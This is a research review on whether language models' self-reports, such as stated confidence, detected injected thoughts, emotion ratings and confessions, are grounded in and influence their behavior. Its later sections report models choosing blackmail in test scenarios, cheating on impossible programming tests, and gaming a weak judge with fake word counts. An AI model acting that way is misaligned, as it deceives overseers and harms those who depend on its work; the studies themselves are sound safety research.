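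Phase 4 intervened on the decision rule and showed that models can change how cautious they are when told to. It did not alter their confidence, so the evidence that confidence itself causes abstention rests on the steering experiment.

### Confidence or the decision to abstain?

The steering vector may represent the decision to abstain as well as confidence, because the margin includes the probability of abstaining. In the large-margin group, average confidence in the answer was 0.64 and the average probability of abstaining was 0.12. In the small-margin group, they were 0.29 and 0.27. The average margins therefore differed by 0.50, of which 0.15 came from the probability of abstaining. Adding the vector might make the model more or less likely to abstain without changing its confidence in its answer.

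Kumaran and colleagues built the vector from phase 2 because researchers usually take steering vectors from the setting in which they will use them, and only phase 2 gave the model a decision that its confidence could influence. They used only correct answers, so that the vector would not simply separate right answers from wrong ones, and they balanced which options the model had chosen. They also repeated the mediation analysis with question difficulty included, and the share of the effect passing through confidence was 71.0 percent. These controls address other explanations but cannot separate confidence from the decision.

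The mediation analysis can't separate them either. Gemma always chose the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the margin was negative. The measure of confidence was the change in that same margin, so it would account for much of the effect on abstention whatever the vector contained.

The researchers' phase 4 results show how the problem can arise. When they measured GPT-4o's confidence with the abstention option present, the measurement already reflected the instructed threshold. This measured confidence correlated so strongly with abstention (−0.91) that they treated it as a result of the decision and used phase 1 confidence instead. But the steering vector came from phase 2, where the model also had the option to abstain.

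Separate evidence suggests that models have a general tendency to withhold answers that has little to do with confidence. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) built three steering vectors for the small model Qwen3-4B: one from ambiguous and clear questions, one from questions about fictional and real things, and one from harmful and harmless requests. Each vector also affected the other kinds of abstention, while random vectors had no effect. A model can be sure how to pick a lock and still refuse to explain it, so these vectors probably share something closer to "don't answer" than to "I don't know." Kumaran and colleagues' vector could also contain some of this general tendency to withhold answers.

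In either case, the experiment shows that an internal signal is causally effective. What that signal represents is less certain.

### Stated confidence from a separate pass

The same study asked models to state their confidence. After phase 1, each model saw the question, the options and its own answer, and chose one of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain." It did this in a separate pass, and the label was not in its context when it later decided whether to abstain.

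The label therefore cannot have caused the abstention. But it predicted abstention in all four models after the researchers accounted for calibrated confidence, difficulty and the other predictors. In GPT-4o's phase 2 decisions, adding stated confidence to the other predictors raised pseudo-R² from 0.153 to 0.215. This suggests that the report and the behavior have a common cause.

That cause could be something about the question, such as an obscure topic, which the ten numbers summarizing each question may have missed because they captured only 23 percent of the variation in the full representation. But Gemma's activations at the end of the question, before it had read the options, contained almost no information about either kind of confidence. What the two share therefore seems to arise mainly when the model considers the possible answers.

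A model's confidence may not be a single internal state. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) traced Gemma 3 27B's stated confidence to its activations at the line break just after the answer. In one experiment, they took a question on which the model had reported high confidence and replaced the activations at that position with those from a question on which it had reported low confidence. Its stated confidence fell, although the words of the question and answer stayed the same. The stated confidence therefore depends on an internal state that forms before anyone asks for it.

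However, steering just before the answer, where the abstention study took its steering vector, had no effect on stated confidence. Activations there do predict both stated and calibrated confidence, but information can be present at a position without the model using it for a given purpose. The state that controls whether a model answers may therefore differ from the state it reports afterwards, even if both draw on the same earlier processing. The two studies used different vectors, so a direct test would apply one vector and measure both abstention and stated confidence.

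### Readiness to stand by an answer

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) describes a later experiment on eight models, four of which reasoned in writing. The models first answered a question and rated their confidence. They then saw their answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know."

Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Across 46 combinations of models, question sets and prompts, the average difference in AUROC (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.16. Calibrated confidence showed no such difference.

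Activations in Gemma 4 31B showed the same pattern. Just after the model answered, before any mention of abstaining, a probe could predict with an AUROC of 0.94 whether the model would later abstain. A probe for whether the answer was correct reached only 0.66. The two probes used almost unrelated directions in the activations.

Kumaran then built a steering vector from answers with high and low stated confidence, and removed the part it shared with a vector for calibrated confidence. Steering toward low confidence increased abstention, and steering toward high confidence reduced it by a smaller amount. The reduction was probably smaller because the model already abstained on only about 15 percent of questions.

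This vector avoids one problem with the earlier one, because it came from activations recorded before the model could abstain. But those activations already contained information about what the model would decide. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence partly reflects how ready the model is to stand by its answer, but doesn't claim that the rating itself causes the decision. On this account, "I am 90 percent sure" partly reports that readiness accurately, even though the words describe the chance of being right.

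*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) found that activations at the same position just after the answer predicted whether a model would notice its own mistakes, even after taking its stated confidence into account. These activations also predicted which mistakes the model could correct. When the researchers corrupted the information about the answer, restoring the activations brought back the model's ability to detect errors.

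### When mistakes become expensive

A good decision maker should also consider the cost of being wrong. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points and abstaining earns nothing. If the chance of being right is c, answering earns c − λ(1 − c) on average, so it pays to answer only when

c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

The threshold is 50 percent for a penalty of 1, about 91 percent for a penalty of 10, and 99 percent for a penalty of 100.

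Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points in tests of ten models released in 2025. The models hardly changed how often they abstained, and still answered almost everything at the highest penalty. Their stated confidence didn't change much either. Telling them to use that confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

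GPT-5-mini often failed to act on its stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, its stated confidence averaged 67 percent. With penalties of 10 or more, only about 26 percent of its decisions matched what its stated confidence implied. When the researchers applied the formula to its stated confidence themselves, its average score, scaled for penalty size, improved from −0.54 to −0.09, so the reports contained useful information that the model did not act on.

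These results are at least partly compatible with the abstention study, because a model can abstain when its confidence is below some fixed level and still ignore the size of the penalty. Kumaran and colleagues also told their models the threshold, while Wang and colleagues' models had to work it out from the penalty. Giving the same models both the penalty and the threshold it implies would show whether they fail to calculate the threshold or fail to act on it.

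Confidence also has only a modest effect on delegation. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) let models either answer a question or pass it to a teammate whose record they had seen, without asking them to report their confidence. After Ackerman accounted for superficial signs of difficulty, a model's decisions had a correlation of at most 0.3 with whether it had previously answered the same question correctly. In the best model, decisions had a correlation of nearly 0.5 with the uncertainty in its earlier answer probabilities. Some models were reluctant to delegate even to a teammate who had answered everything correctly.

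### How training could produce this behavior

Rewards can teach a model to act on its confidence, but only if they make abstaining worthwhile. Suppose a model earns 1 point for each correct answer and has a 90 percent chance of being right on half of its questions and a 30 percent chance on the rest. If mistakes carry no penalty, it averages 0.60 points per question by answering everything and 0.45 by abstaining on the harder half, so training favors always answering. If each mistake loses 1 point, those averages become 0.20 and 0.40, so training favors abstaining when the model's confidence is low. A model trained mostly without a penalty for mistakes might behave as Wang and colleagues found.

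Developers train models to abstain. According to *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), earlier methods fine-tuned models to write "I don't know" on questions beyond their knowledge. More recent methods use reinforcement learning to reward models directly for abstaining when they should, which reduces made-up answers more effectively.

*Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need to know which answers are right. It scores each answer by the average log-probability that the model gave to its own words:

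s = (1/m) Σ log p(tᵢ | question, earlier words)

where t₁ to t_m are the answer's tokens. It then fine-tunes the model to write "I'm not sure" on the questions with the lowest scores and to repeat its own answers on the rest. This rewards a link between an internal signal and a behavior, whether or not the signal is accurate. A model could also satisfy this training by learning which topics tend to have low scores, so a test would still have to alter the signal.

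Pretraining could have supplied much of the same behavior. Predicting text well requires probabilities that match how often each continuation occurs, which gives the model a usable signal of uncertainty. Human writing also teaches it that people who seem unsure often decline to answer. Post-training might then only adjust how uncertain the model must be before it abstains. Abstention rates varied widely across the four models, and confidence predicted abstention in all of them. These findings fit this explanation, but they would also fit if all four developers had rewarded abstention.

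Ackerman found differences between models of similar ability and suggests that post-training may contribute to them. Kumaran suggests that post-training may reward confidence-like signals for regulating caution and style without tying them closely to correctness. Neither compared the same model before and after post-training, so neither can say which stage of training created the link. Kumaran and colleagues also leave this question open. Running phases 1 to 3 on saved versions of one model from each stage would help answer it, although a base model might need examples in its prompt to understand the task.

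### Editing the stated confidence

None of these experiments changed a model's stated confidence and then observed what the model did next. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* comes closest. It found that inserting a sentence in favor of another action often changed an agent's choice. In the same test, a sentence supporting the action the agent already preferred raised that action's average probability from 0.757 to 0.989, and a sentence of similar form that named no action changed the preferred action in 9.6 percent of cases.

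The second result is a useful baseline because it shows how often an inserted sentence changes a decision without arguing for anything. An edited statement of confidence would have to change decisions more often than that. But both the supportive sentence and the one for another action were about the action, not the agent's confidence.

The later Kumaran experiment would be easy to adapt. After the model answers, researchers could write "Almost certain" in its context on some trials and "Unlikely" on others, then ask it whether to keep the answer. The activations just after the answer would be the same in both cases, so any difference in the model's decisions would come from the rating. Researchers could repeat this with the rating attributed to another model to test whether it matters that the words appear to be the model's own.

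### When software acts on the report

Developers can also make a report control behavior by connecting it to other software. In *MetaCogAgent*, Wang and Shu (2026) gave 700 tasks to three GPT-4 agents, one instructed for reasoning, one for retrieving information and one for coding. Before starting a task, an agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100. The software combines this rating with the agent's past success on similar tasks, giving the rating a weight of 60 percent. If the combined score is below about 50 percent, the software gets ratings from the other agents and passes the task to the most confident one. If none is confident enough, all three attempt the task and vote.

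The full system got 82.4 percent of tasks right. Replacing the self-assessment with a fixed confidence score reduced this to 75.6 percent, and removing only the stated rating reduced it to 78.1 percent, about 30 fewer tasks than the full system. The rating affects performance here because the software reads it, whether or not GPT-4 would have acted on it unaided.

The size of the benefit is less certain. The paper reports 77.3 percent accuracy without delegation, when each agent does the tasks it receives in turn. A separate baseline in which agents take turns appears almost identical but scored only 61.8 percent. Something other than delegation may therefore account for much of the system's advantage over that baseline.

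## Reports of injected thoughts and inner states

Researchers can check a model's stated confidence against its answers, but they have no comparable way to check reports of most inner states. If a model writes that it is thinking about bread, nobody can tell from the sentence alone whether anything inside the model corresponds to it. In concept injection, researchers plant a known state in the model and then ask the model about it, so they can compare its report with what they planted.

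### Planting a thought

Lindsey introduced the method in 2025 with Anthropic's Claude models. To get a vector for "bread", he recorded a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for the same request about other words. He then told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" into its activations and asked whether it detected one. On some trials he added the vector throughout the question and the answer.

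A model steered toward a concept, such as bread, tends to mention it anyway, so naming the concept is weak evidence that the model detected the injection. Under Lindsey's strict criterion, a trial counts only if the model reports an injected thought before it mentions the concept, and then names the concept correctly. The model can't base that report on reading its own output, because it has not yet written anything about the concept.

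Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. Without an injection, the released models claimed to detect a thought in none of 100 trials.

Lindsey tested several simpler explanations. The same vectors did not make the model answer yes to unrelated questions whose usual answer was no. A model might also claim to detect a thought because saying yes lets it talk about the injected concept, so another version of the prompt invited it to discuss any concept after saying no. Opus 4.1 still detected 18 percent of injections. It detected random vectors in 9 of 100 trials, and only at a much greater strength.

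The result depends heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", 2 of 50 responses suggested real detection. Successful reports also contain details that nobody can verify. One called the injected thought "overly intense", a description the model may have made up.

Each trial ends with the report, so these results are evidence of grounding and not of any effect on later behavior.

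### Disowning words and thinking on request

In another experiment, Lindsey showed a model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but wrote the model's answer himself, using a random word such as "bread". When he asked whether the model had meant to say that, it usually called the word an accident. If he injected the concept of bread into the model's activations before the inserted word, the model more often accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason for it. Injecting the concept after the inserted word did not have this effect.

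The model therefore seems to compare the word with what it had been about to write. Changing the earlier activations changed whether the model disowned the word, so the self-monitoring signal used in this comparison affects the model's output. Disowning words can be useful, since people sometimes write the start of a model's reply to trick it into breaking its rules. But disowning a word is a self-report, and the experiment did not test whether writing "that was an accident" changed what the model did afterwards.

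Lindsey also tested whether models can control their internal states. He asked them to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and measured how closely their activations matched the vector for that word. The match was closer when he told them to think about the word than when he told them not to, but in both cases it was above the level for other words. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as an instruction. In Opus 4.1 the match faded by the final layer, so the thought had almost no influence on the text. The experiment shows that instructions can change a model's internal state, but it involves no self-report, and Lindsey notes that the ability may not require introspection.

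### How one model detects an injection

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how Gemma 3 27B detects injected concepts across its 62 layers. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 and found two groups of features that mattered for detection. A feature is a component of a network's activity that responds to a particular pattern.

Gate features push the model toward answering "No". They are most active when there is no injection and become less active as an injection gets stronger. Evidence carriers respond to injections, each in its own preferred direction, and suppress the gates. This weakens the default "No", so the model can report a thought. There are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, and no small group of them is essential.

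The researchers tested this by intervening on the features. Resetting the gates to their normal activity during an injection cut the detection rate from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. Copying the gates' activity from injection trials into trials without an injection made the model claim to detect a thought in up to 25.1 percent of those trials. Disabling the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate. By contrast, disabling the features that most strongly promote "Yes" made no meaningful difference.

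Naming the concept relies largely on other mechanisms in later layers. When the researchers reset the gates and forced the model to begin with "Yes", it still named the right concept 46.2 percent of the time, compared with 57.7 percent before the reset.

Training to refuse requests also suppresses these reports. Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals, and at a lower injection strength the detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. The model both detected the injection and named the concept in 24.1 percent of trials, up from 4.6 percent, so most of the extra detections came without a correct name. The researchers suggest that post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts, which leads them to deny injected ones too. If so, training changed what the model says about a state without removing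 its ability to detect that state.

The researchers tested saved versions of another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, from successive stages of training to find out when detection appears. After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good responses, it reported detecting injected thoughts more often without an injection than with one. Reliable detection first appeared after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The researchers then trained the fine-tuned version further in several ways.

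| Further training | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| Imitating only the preferred responses | −13.5 |
| DPO with shuffled preferences | +0.6 |
| DPO with reversed preferences | −21.8 |

Good examples are therefore not enough without the contrast between better and worse responses. Lindsey advised Macar and Yang on the project, so their work is not fully independent of his original result.

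### An ability nobody trained

Models don't encounter injected vectors during ordinary training, so gradient descent cannot have selected reports of them for accuracy. The ability to report them must be a by-product of training for something else, and it is unclear whether that was also a form of self-monitoring.

Lindsey also thinks the mechanism for detecting injected thoughts developed for some other purpose. He doesn't say what that purpose was, but he does suggest one for the ability to disown inserted words. Tracking how likely each word was helps a model predict later text, and checking words against its own earlier predictions could help an assistant notice what someone else has written into its reply. If the same tracking also explained the detection of injected thoughts, training would have favored self-monitoring for its effects, and reports of injected thoughts would be a by-product.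 He suggests that a related ability, telling injected thoughts apart from written text, may come from learning to represent characters' mental states in order to predict what the characters say about themselves.

Macar and colleagues' figures also fit a less impressive explanation, in which post-training may mainly have taught Gemma to say no by default, and an injection disturbs the features that produce the "No". Before post-training, Gemma claimed to detect an injected thought in about 40 percent of trials, whether or not there was one. After post-training, it did so in about 39 percent of trials with a strong injection and in none without one.

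The researchers could remove any one subject area from the preference data without losing the ability, and each area alone produced it to some extent. This suggests that the ability didn't develop for a particular purpose, such as spotting inserted words, because it would then depend on training data that serves that purpose. In Lindsey's experiments, the layer where injections most affected whether the model disowned a word was different from the layer that worked best for detecting thoughts, so disowning words and detecting thoughts probably use different mechanisms.

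Part of the mechanism may have first developed to process surprise in human writing, since some evidence carriers respond to interjections and abrupt changes of topic. Researchers could disable the carriers and gates and check whether the model gets worse at anything else that training rewarded, such as catching its own mistakes. If it doesn't, we would have little reason to think that training favored this mechanism because it monitors the model's own states.

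### The entropy objection

In a forum post, *Introspection or entropy?*, Agastya Sridharan argues that an injection simply makes a model less certain of whatever it was going to answer. A model that would otherwise firmly say "No" therefore sometimes says "Yes", and it then names the matching concept because the injected vector is still active.

We can measure a model's preference between "Yes" and "No" as the gap ln(P(yes) / P(no)), which is negative when "No" is more likely. Lindsey's control with unrelated questions could miss a change in this gap. Suppose an injection halves every gap. If "Is the Earth flat?" starts at −12, the chance of a "Yes" rises from 0.0006 to 0.25 percent, which 100 trials would probably not reveal. If the question about injected thoughts starts at −4, the chance rises from 1.8 to 12 percent.

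Sridharan measured these gaps in 14 open models. On average, injections moved answers to the detection question toward "Yes" by only 0.013 more than answers to factual questions, a difference that chance could easily produce. The gaps in individual models ranged from −2.83 to +4.14. In several models, injections also moved answers to questions such as "Is the Earth round?" toward "No", which a general bias toward "Yes" would not cause.

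In the concept-mismatch test, researchers ask a model whether it detects a thought about oceans. The injected concept is "oceans" on some trials and something very different, such as "masquerades", on others. If the model could read the content of its state, it should say yes more often when the concepts match. None of the 14 models did so to a statistically significant degree.

Other evidence confirms that naming a concept is a poor test of detection. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) injected the concept "lightning" into two models that carry a recurrent state from token to token, and started their answers with "Yes, I detect an injected thought." Both models then ranked "lightning" as the most likely next word, although it ranked below 18,000th without the injection. Across the concepts tested, one model ranked the right word first in 49 of 101 cases and the other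 in 93 of 99. The paper says that this does not establish spontaneous detection.

One reply to Sridharan is that the steering should stop before the model answers. A researcher who uses this method commented on the post that the injected vector then can't put the concept's name into the answer, so the model has to get it from activations stored earlier. Macar and colleagues report that in this group's experiments, a Qwen model's detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent when the prompt included accurate information about how introspection could work. They also cite Victor Godet, who raised a similar objection about a bias toward "Yes" but later found above-chance detection in a task without a yes-or-no answer.

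Lost certainty also can't explain the highest detection rates. If an injection only shrinks the gap toward zero, the chance of a yes can approach 50 percent but never exceed it, but Gemma detected "trees" in 97 percent of trials. The mismatch test also doesn't distinguish a model that detects nothing from one that detects an injection without knowing its content, because both would answer the same way whichever concept was present. Macar and colleagues found separate mechanisms for detecting an injection and naming its concept, which suggests that at least some models are of the second kind.

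But their mechanism also supports part of Sridharan's argument. Many of the gate features respond to negative answers in general, so suppressing them might weaken a "No" to any question, including one about the shape of the Earth. Researchers could settle this by measuring how much the same gates contribute to the shift on factual questions.

Sridharan accepts that the reports can be accurate and grounded in limited cases. The disagreement is about whether the model represents its own state before describing it. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* argues that detecting a change caused inside the model counts as introspective access, even if the mechanism is anomaly detection, provided the answer is not a direct translation of the change. It also cites experiments by Rivera and Africa in which being able to detect steering did not ensure that a model could resist it.

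### Ratings of happiness and focus

Injected concepts are artificial, so Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, looked for states that arise in ordinary conversation. They had a 3-billion-parameter Llama model hold 40 conversations about everyday topics. After each of ten turns, they asked the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, to rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was from 0 to 9.

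For each quality, they found a direction in the activations by comparing responses under opposite instructions, such as to be happy or sad. They then measured the model's activations along that direction just before the question.

The ratings the model actually wrote hardly varied. For some qualities it gave almost the same number every time. To recover more information, Martorell and Bianchi calculated the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability P(i) that the model gave to each digit i:

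E = Σ i · P(i)

If a model gives 7 a probability of 0.9 and 8 a probability of 0.1, E is 7.1. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, E is 7.4. In both cases the most likely rating is 7.

The correlations between these averages and the internal directions ranged from 0.40 for focus to 0.76 for interest. Steering the model along a direction also changed the matching rating, by 1.5 to 3.2 points over the full steering range for happiness, interest and focus. The hidden ratings are therefore partly grounded. For happiness and impulsivity, however, the researchers chose the direction's sign to match the ratings, so the positive sign of those correlations is not independent evidence.

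A larger Llama model did much better on happiness and interest, with correlations of 0.93 and 0.96. It did worse on the other two, with no reliable correlation for impulsivity and a correlation of −0.23 for focus.

A rating can influence later behavior only through the digit in the context or the activations at that position. If the digit is 7 in every state, the digit itself carries no information about the state. The experiment also discarded each rating before the conversation continued, so it could not measure whether the ratings affected what the model did next.

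### Desperation with and without words

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) examined how a model's internal states affect its behavior. Researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, and derived a vector for each emotion from the model's activations. They then steered the model with these vectors in blackmail scenarios and in programming tasks whose tests it could not pass honestly.

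Without steering, an early version of the model chose blackmail 22 percent of the time. Steering toward desperation raised this rate, and steering toward calm lowered it. The vectors had the same effects on cheating in the programming tasks. Their content probably matters, because a general disturbance would be unlikely to push behavior in opposite directions.

The model's text showed the effect of steering only some of the time. Steering the model away from calm led it to cheat, with outbursts in capital letters and lines such as "What if I'm supposed to CHEAT?" Steering it toward desperation increased cheating just as much, but in some cases its written reasoning showed no sign of emotion.

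In those cases, the state changed the behavior without the model first reporting an emotion. This fits the finding that deleting stated motives barely changed models' decisions to blackmail, although that study tested other models. But calm reasoning is not a false report, and a model might have described its state accurately if someone had asked. Where the outbursts appeared, they may have encouraged the cheating, or the steering may have caused both.

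### Putting human feelings into words

Psychologists have studied whether naming an emotion, which they call affect labeling, changes it. In *Putting Feelings Into Words* (2007), Lieberman, Eisenberger and colleagues scanned the brains of 30 people as they looked at faces, most of them frightened or angry. Participants chose a word for the emotion in one task and a name that suited the pictured person's gender in another.

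The amygdala, a brain region that responds to emotional images, was less active when people labeled the emotion. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how quickly people answered. Part of the right prefrontal cortex was more active during labeling, and people with a larger increase there tended to have a larger drop in amygdala activity.

The gender task is a good control because it also involves looking at one face and choosing a word, and differs only in what the word describes. But the participants were labeling other people's expressions, and the study measured brain activity, not later behavior.

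Levy-Gigi and Shamay-Tsoory (2022), in *Affect labeling*, asked 63 people to choose the label that best described their feeling about an unpleasant picture. Choosing a label reduced their distress whether they did it while viewing the picture, immediately afterwards or ten seconds later.

*Feelings Into Words* tested longer-lasting effects in people who were afraid of spiders. They repeatedly faced a live spider while either labeling their emotions, thinking about the situation differently, distracting themselves or doing nothing extra. A week later, with a different spider in another place, the labeling group had weaker skin responses than the other groups. The labeling group also came slightly closer to the spider than the distraction group, though the statistical evidence was marginal, but did not report less fear. Putting a feeling into words may change a person's later responses without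 changing how they describe the feeling.

### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published an equivalent experiment on language models' reports of inner states. Researchers would keep the internal state the same, change what the model reports about it, and have someone who can't see the report measure the model's later behavior.

The impossible programming tasks would be a good place to start. Researchers could let the model fail a few times, with or without steering toward desperation, and then have it write either "I'm calm" or "I'm getting desperate". The two runs in each pair would be identical up to that sentence. Researchers would remove the sentence before scoring the code so that it could not influence the scorer.

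The table gives invented cheating rates for three possible results.

| Effect of the report | Unsteered, "calm" | Unsteered, "desperate" | Steered, "calm" | Steered, "desperate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Encourages behavior that matches the words | 10% | 18% | 30% | 38% |
| Works like affect labeling | 10% | 10% | 30% | 20% |

Pretraining makes the second result plausible, because desperate characters in human writing often break rules. The third result would mean that naming the state reduces its influence. Reliably distinguishing a rate of 30 percent from one of 38 percent would take about 550 runs per condition, which is feasible for a program but would be a very large study with people.

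An unrelated self-description of the same length would serve as a baseline, much like the gender task. Researchers could also attribute the words to another model, as in the proposed test of edited confidence ratings.

Lindsey's models often disowned words someone else had written for them, so a model might ignore an inserted "I'm calm". Resampling, as in the blackmail study, would avoid this because the model would write the reports itself.

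They would also need to stop steering once the model has written the report. Affect labeling seems to work by changing the emotional response, and continued steering could hide a similar change in the model by forcing the state back. Measuring the desperation vector again after the report would show whether the report had changed the state or affected the code in some other way.

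## Training models to describe themselves

Nobody trained models to report injected thoughts, so those reports are by-products of other training. Developers can also train self-reports directly, by fine-tuning a model on correct descriptions of itself or by rewarding descriptions that a judge considers accurate. The gradient then shapes the report's wording whether or not the model uses the report to guide its behavior.

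### Questions with known answers

Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, ask whether an AI system's statements could ever be evidence that it has experiences or desires. Such statements are currently poor evidence, since a model may write "I am in pain" only because people write it. They propose training a model on many questions about itself that researchers can already answer, then asking it questions they can't answer.

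The training questions range from whether the model knows the answer to a factual question to which part of the input most influenced its response. Researchers would hold back whole categories of question from training to see whether the skill carries over. They would also remove descriptions of the model from its training text and keep it from studying its own earlier outputs, so it has to rely on its internal states.

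Other training can bias the answers. Training on human writing pushes a model toward claiming feelings, while developers may reward it for denying them. A romantic chatbot may please its users more by claiming emotions, and a system that pursues a goal could claim to be sad because that gets people to help it. Perez and Long suggest tagging any training text that could distort self-reports, so that the model can learn to treat it separately. They would also discard self-reports about feelings during RLHF, so that the model isn't rewarded for either claiming or denying them.

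To measure what the training adds, they would train a second copy of the model on similar questions that require no self-knowledge. If the first copy claimed to feel pain in 30 percent of its answers and the second in 10 percent, they would take the ratio, 3, as the contribution of the self-knowledge training. All these methods are meant to make reports accurate and grounded, but none rewards the model for acting on what it reports.

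### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behavior. In one task, the prompt is "Near the summits of Mount" and the model has to give the second character of what it would write next. If it would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The models had to answer without a chain of thought. The researchers trained each model on about 30,000 examples and tested it on kinds of prompts left out of the training.

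They also trained a second model on the same facts about the first model's behavior and then had it predict that behavior, as a control much like Nisbett and Wilson's observers.

| Model to predict | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model could, so the advantage does not come from one model being more capable. More data did not close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama leveled off at about 35 percent after 10,000 examples.

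Next, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behavior by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of these examples asked for a prediction. On prompts where GPT-4o's behavior had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4 percent of the time and the old behavior 21.7 percent of the time. Changing the behavior changed the reports, which is evidence that the reports are grounded.

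Binder and colleagues suspect that the model works out what it would write and then extracts the property it was asked about. If so, the computation that selects "Fuji" causes both the prediction and the behavior. The prediction can't influence the behavior, because the model produces them in separate contexts.

This explanation fits the failures. When the response would be long, the models did no better than always guessing the most common answer. For example, they could not predict the sentiment of a movie review they would write or the name of a story's main character. Newer models can do much more before they write anything, so this limit may have changed since 2024. The models also had no special insight into whether they would give in when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5 percent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5 percent.

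### Reporting the weights behind a choice

A model can predict what it will choose without being able to report why. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on choices that were consistently risk-seeking or risk-averse. The models could then describe their new tendency, even though the training data contained only examples of the behavior and nothing in the context revealed it.

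Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, extended this method from broad tendencies to exact numbers. They invented 100 decision makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, and gave each a random weight between −100 and 100 for five attributes, such as ceiling height and natural light. Macbeth chooses whichever condo has the higher score

Σ ωᵢ oᵢ

where ωᵢ is his weight for attribute i and oᵢ is how much of it the condo has. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini trained on 50 choices by each decision maker, without ever seeing the weights. The researchers then estimated, from thousands of new choices, the weights each model was actually using. These closely followed the intended ones, with correlations of .84 and .87.

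In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. They later fine-tuned the models on correct reports for half the decision makers and tested them on the other half. The table shows how well the reported weights correlated with the weights behind the choices.

| Reports | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Trained preferences, guesses by the original model | .10 | −.01 |
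| Trained preferences, before training on reports | .54 | .50 |
| Trained preferences, after training on reports | .74 | .75 |
| Preferences the model already had, before training on reports | .46 | .40 |
| Preferences the model already had, after training on reports | .71 | .70 |

Common sense can't explain the results because the weights were random, and the original models' guesses confirm this. The last two rows are the most interesting because training on reports of artificial preferences also improved reports of preferences that nobody had trained into the models. The best result Plunkett and colleagues cite for people is about .80.

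They don't claim that the models introspect. The weight changes from fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices may also have taught the model to describe his preferences correctly. The same explanation could apply to Betley and colleagues' result. The reports would then be accurate because the same training shaped both the choices and the reports, even if the model used no information about its own decisions when it answered.

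The reports also could not have influenced the choices, since the two never appeared in the same conversation. The researchers also seem to have estimated the weights from choices made before they trained the reports. Repeating the choices after that training would show whether learning to describe a preference alters it. An even more informative test would be to train one copy on false reports, for example that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings when he likes them, and see whether its choices shift to match those reports.

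### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes Manas Joglekar and colleagues' method for training a model to admit what it did wrong. After the model has answered a user, a system message asks it for a confession. The model lists the instructions it should have followed, says whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty.

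Let x be the request, a the answer, k the confession, R the reward for the answer and H the reward for honesty. The gradient then has two terms:

mean[ R ∇log π(a | x) ] + mean[ H ∇log π(k | x, a) ]

H appears only in the second term, so the model loses nothing by admitting that it cheated. If H also multiplied the first gradient, training would favor answers that are easy to confess to accurately. Tan and colleagues' models learned something similar when a scoring rule rewarded wrong answers given with low confidence.

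OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and gave it tests designed to provoke misbehavior. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases. That appears to be a share of all responses, so the share of violations that went unconfessed would be higher. If half the responses broke an instruction, it would be about 9 percent.

One experiment shows especially clearly that a model can be honest about bad behavior without stopping it. The model had to write text with a fixed number of words in each sentence, such as a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. A weak judge that was bad at counting scored both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after a sentence regardless of its real length, and this often fooled the judge. As training went on, the answers fooled the judge more often, but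 the confessions became more accurate. By the end, the model still failed at the task but admitted nearly all of its failures.

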